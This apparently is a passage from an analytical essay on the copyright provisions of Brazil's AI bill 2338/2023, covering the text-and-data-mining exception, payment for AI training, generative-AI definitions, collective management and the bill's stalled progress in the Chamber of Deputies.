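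They say that Article 63 is not limited to "certain special cases", because it lets several kinds of institution use works on a large scale for any kind of AI training. They also say that it affects the rights to distribute works and communicate them to the public, although research does not require this. They are wrong about those rights, since paragraph 2 of the article forbids displaying or disseminating the works. Their complaint about scale is more serious. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel rejected an American exception that let most of the country's bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. Article 63 also has many beneficiaries, but it allows them only one activity, without commercial purposes, so it probably qualifies as a special case, though no court has decided the point.

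The publishers say that Article 63 would conflict with normal exploitation by destroying any chance of a Brazilian market in training licences. But Cid's own report that AI companies are already approaching publishers for licences suggests otherwise, since those companies could not use Article 63. Publishers would lose only the licences they might sell to universities and the other exempt bodies. This loss would be small for a publisher of novels but perhaps significant for a scientific publisher, whose main customers are universities. Universities would still need lawful access to the works, which often means a paid subscription.

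The third step concerns harm to rights holders. Article 63 does set criteria for using the works, although Cid and Morato say it sets none. It rules out any prejudice to rights holders' economic interests, which is stricter than the treaties' ban on unreasonable prejudice. The publishers have a stronger argument when they say that nobody controls what happens to the works afterwards. Cid cites LAION, a German non-profit that compiled links to billions of captioned images, which companies then used to train commercial image generators. A photographer sued LAION, and in 2024 a Hamburg court held that an exception for research covered its copying.

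The same thing could happen under Article 63. The ban on disseminating works may not cover a list of links or a trained model, and an independent institute need not be tied to the company that later uses its results. In *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025), the Culture Ministry's copyright office, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, proposed strengthening the article's safeguard against this "data laundering". It also asserted that mining fails two parts of the three-step test, without specifying which. If that is right, a stronger safeguard might not be enough for the article to pass the test.

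Schirru, in *Contribuições da EGEDA Brasil para o PL 2338/2023*, wants to loosen the same safeguard. Because universities often have links with companies, which Brazil's Innovation Law encourages, he would exclude only institutions in which a for-profit supplier of generative AI holds most of the shares or has decision-making power. He is right that the present wording could punish ordinary research partnerships. But the problem with LAION was how companies used its results, not who owned it. Requiring companies to pay when they take over a model or dataset built under Article 63 would address that more directly.

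Cid also argues that generative AI has made an exception redundant, because the European Union wrote its own before the technology existed. This does not follow, since researchers still mine texts for purposes unrelated to generating new ones. Morato would delete Article 63 but keep the other four articles, which would leave universities worse off than they are today. The Recife university would have to pay for its dengue study under Article 65, because it mines articles to train a program. Deleting Article 63 would also hurt rights holders, because its paragraph 4 extends the exception to public and private bodies that mine works to combat copyright infringement.

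Schirru also wants journalism back in the exception. In August 2026 he told Congress's advisory communication council about Aos Fatos, a fact-checking project that searches social networks and public sources for phrases common in disinformation. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he also cited studies in which countries that make researchers ask permission for text and data mining produce a smaller share of mining research. This is better evidence than the innovation rankings Souza used in 2022, but it doesn't show that exceptions increase research, because countries that already do a lot of it may be readier to pass them.

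Adding the word "journalism" to Article 63 would not be enough. The article bars commercial purposes, which Article 42 did not, so a newspaper that sells subscriptions might still not qualify. Sérgio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio (ITS), suggested to the Special Committee that competition with the works may matter more than commercial purpose. A test based on competition would help newspapers more than adding "journalism" would. Journalists' organisations have not asked for either change. At the hearing on 10 September 2025, the journalists' federation Fenaj and the digital news association Ajor asked for disclosure and payment, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript. They probably expect to gain more by selling articles to AI companies than by mining other people's articles.

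### Payment for training

On 8 April 2024, bodies from music, film, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to the senators to ask for prior consent, control over how developers use works, and payment. In the letter, which the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) put online, they opposed new exceptions and wanted any that Congress still adopted to exclude commercial training. In August, Pro-Música Brasil (2024) wrote that Gomes had accepted the letter's suggestions.

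The Senate gave creators disclosure and payment but did not clearly require their consent. In its 2025 slides, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais matched authors' constitutional rights with articles of the bill, but listed no article for prior authorisation. Marina Pita, of the presidency's communication department, said in August 2026 that under the government's model everyone's work is in the system by default and the market then arranges payment. So the government treats Article 64 as an opt-out, although a court could read it differently. Victor Drummond, who heads the actors' rights association Interartis, acknowledged in September 2025 that the bill might suit the owners of AI tools better than the current law does.

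Well-known musicians campaigned for the payment rule. Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat attended Senate committee sessions, according to *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* (2024) by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. The singer Marina Sena told reporters that "no one here is fighting against artificial intelligence", but that companies earning billions from people's work should compensate them. Her argument does not depend on lost sales, which would be hard to prove for any one song. The timetable also favoured the campaign, since the copyright rules would apply 180 days after publication, well before most of the law.

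The Culture Ministry argues on economic grounds that protected works are an input for generative AI companies. It wants the law to recognise them as one so that the companies can claim a tax credit for what they pay, with the state bearing part of the cost. Calling works an input does not by itself prove that developers should pay for them, because developers also use facts and ideas, which are free. The stronger argument for payment is that developers copy the works, and the 1998 law already requires permission for that.

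The ministry's copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, went further in August 2026 and counted at least seven breaches of the 1998 law for each work and each use, including copying, adding works to a database and breaking technical protections. He reasoned that developers must have broken such protections because they had collected everything on the internet. This is doubtful as a general claim, since many web pages have no technical protections.

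Branco still objects mainly that a duty to pay would drive training abroad, because under the Berne Convention a Brazilian author must rely on the law of the country where the copying happens. He added in August 2026 that large companies can afford licences that start-ups and non-profits cannot, so the duty could strengthen the large companies it was meant to restrain.

Other critics told the committee that the whole industry, including start-ups, would bear the cost. They asked the Chamber to let companies use Article 63. They also asked it to limit the disclosure duty to the names of the databases used, because a small firm's main advantage may be the details of its data and methods. Letting companies use Article 63 would leave Article 65 with little effect, since a commercial developer with lawful access could then mine for free.

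The government proposed closing a gap the Senate had left on foreign training by requiring companies to pay whenever they offer a system on the Brazilian market, wherever they trained it. This would remove most of the incentive to move training abroad, because a company would owe the same whether it trained in São Paulo or Tokyo. Payment would depend on selling in Brazil rather than on copying there. Branco warned that applying Brazilian law abroad might raise problems in international law, and the authorities would need a foreign company's records to calculate what it owed.

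Both sides also appeal to legal certainty. Carla Egydio of Ajor said that if Congress leaves copyright out, the courts will decide the matter case by case. Critics reply that developers cannot plan for a payment with no stated price. Pita wants companies to have a single place to pay, through collective associations, and the market to set the amount under the competition authority's supervision. Companies would then not know the amount until the first agreements were signed.

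### Limiting the duties to generative AI

EGEDA, which collects royalties for audiovisual rights holders, asked the Chamber to apply Articles 62, 64, 65 and 66 only to generative AI. Schirru, who wrote its proposals, argues that only generative systems produce works that can replace human ones. He would keep Article 63 for every kind of AI and extend it to individual researchers.

The two sides come closest to agreeing that generative systems should be treated differently from other AI. The ministry wants to charge for training only when the system is generative. Egydio told the committee that her concern was generative systems, not all AI. Branco pointed out that medical or climate databases may be protected too, although systems trained on them rarely produce anything that replaces the originals. The law professor Juliano Maranhão, in *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, tied fair pay for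 authors to the commercial use of generative systems.

EGEDA's wording, however, would exempt some companies from payment without giving them a right to copy. Suppose a bank trains a program on newspaper articles to detect fraud. The bank would owe nothing under Article 65, since the program generates no text, but it could not use Article 63 because its purpose is commercial. The 1998 law would then apply, and it may require permission from every newspaper. If the Chamber wants such companies to mine freely, it has to write that into Article 63.

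The bill's definition of generative AI also needs work. Diogo Cortiz, a researcher at the Catholic University of São Paulo, told the committee that it covers models intended to generate or "significantly" modify content, and that "significantly" has no technical meaning. The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code but leaves out 3D models and biological data.

Cortiz's more important criticism was that the Senate concentrated on training. Most large commercial chatbots now also search the web when a user asks a question, and may draw on articles that were not in their training data. A developer can list its training data in advance, but not the pages its chatbot will retrieve to answer future questions. But an answer is much easier to trace to pages the system has just retrieved than to its training data. He gave the example of ProRata, a company whose chatbot shows what percentage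 of an answer came from each source.

Article 62 counts the "application" of a system as part of development, so a newspaper could argue that retrieval is already covered. The copyright secretary thought the text was not explicit enough and asked the Chamber to clarify it. Retrieval may matter more to the press than training, because a chatbot that summarises the morning's news competes with newspapers.

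As evidence of the damage, the secretary cited a study published by the European Parliament in which the share of searches ending without a click rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025. He also blamed AI for a 55% fall in Business Insider's search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but that period began before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have caused the whole fall. Fenaj told the deputies that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, though most of that decade also came before chatbots.

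### Who would receive the money

According to the Senado Federal transcript, the secretary told the communication council that two of Brazil's largest newspapers had reached agreements with OpenAI. Folha de S.Paulo sued the company and then settled, he said, and O Estado de S. Paulo licensed its content. He called the Folha agreement a kind of confession, arguing that OpenAI would not have negotiated if it thought it had done nothing wrong. That is too strong, because companies also settle cases to avoid costs and risk, and no court ruled on whether the training was lawful.

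The two deals support Egydio's warning that without collective bargaining only large rights holders will be able to negotiate. Her association has 155 news outlets, and few of them could afford a lawsuit against OpenAI. The deals show that big publishers can obtain licences before the bill becomes law, though they don't prove that small outlets will get nothing. The main argument for Article 65 is therefore that other rights holders need it. The secretary added that such licences are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the price is fair or whether any of the money reaches the journalists.

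Payment under Article 65 goes to rights holders, and Branco reminded the committee that authors who have transferred their economic rights no longer hold them. A publisher could collect the fee for a novel while the chatbot competes with the novelist's next book. Pita replied that if media companies do well, the creative work they buy becomes more valuable and artists benefit. That may be true for a star with several offers, but it gives little assurance to a writer who has already signed away the rights.

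Under the government's proposals, individual creators could not waive or transfer their right to payment, and collective associations would manage it for them and for very small companies. Drummond said this matters to performers because Brazilian actors receive nothing when others reuse their recorded performances. During the pandemic, he said, 1,200 of his association's 3,000 members asked it for R$600 to buy food, and it could help just over a hundred of them.

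Compulsory collective management has its own difficulties. The ministry noted in its 2025 slides that the Constitution protects freedom of association, so an association would probably have to pay non-members as well. The payments may also be tiny, as Pita conceded when she asked whether a musician with one song lives on royalties today. In the earlier example, a novelist would receive only R$40 per novel.

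Schirru favours a levy on large generative AI companies, in addition to licences. The money would go to public AI research, culture and a basic income for creative workers. Collecting a levy does not require tracing which works a model used, which is useful when developers train one model on another's output. The levy could also support journalism, where most of the cost lies in finding facts, which copyright does not protect. Pita objected that copyright is a private right, so authors could still sue a company that had paid the levy. She noted that telecoms companies pay into a fund for Brazilian film and television without gaining any right to copy the works. But Schirru did not propose to replace copyright, so they disagree more about whether companies should pay for both the levy and licences than about principle.

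### The bill in the Chamber

The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set a deadline of 25 November for Ribeiro's report and scheduled the Special Committee's vote for the end of the year at the latest. The committee held twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). Morato and the ministry presented their cases at the 2 September hearing on generative AI and copyright. Music, publishing and literary organisations gave every committee member a joint letter that day, according to *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* (2025), a presentation for the hearing.

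Ribeiro revealed little about his position, saying at the hearing on 10 September that there are no good or bad texts, only the one the Chamber approves. The November deadline passed without a report. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the text was still being drafted and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate has the final say on any changes the Chamber makes, so senators could restore the copyright section if deputies removed it.

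On 8 July Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute, wrote in *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) that the Chamber was discussing whether to delete all or part of the section. She did not name the deputies involved or cite a draft. She was asking the institute to study the matter, so her document is evidence of concern among copyright lawyers but not of a settled plan.

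The communication council was still waiting for Ribeiro's report when it met on 3 August. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) summarized the speakers' view that journalism and copyright should be protected without blocking innovation. None of the five invited speakers represented a technology company. By early December there was no sign of a report or a vote.

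When a new legislature begins on 1 February 2027, the Chamber will archive most unfinished bills. Its rules exempt bills that came from the Senate, so Bill 2338/2023 should carry over, but the Special Committee will end with the current legislature because it is temporary. If the Chamber has not voted by then, its next president will have to decide whether to create a new committee, and Ribeiro may no longer be the rapporteur.
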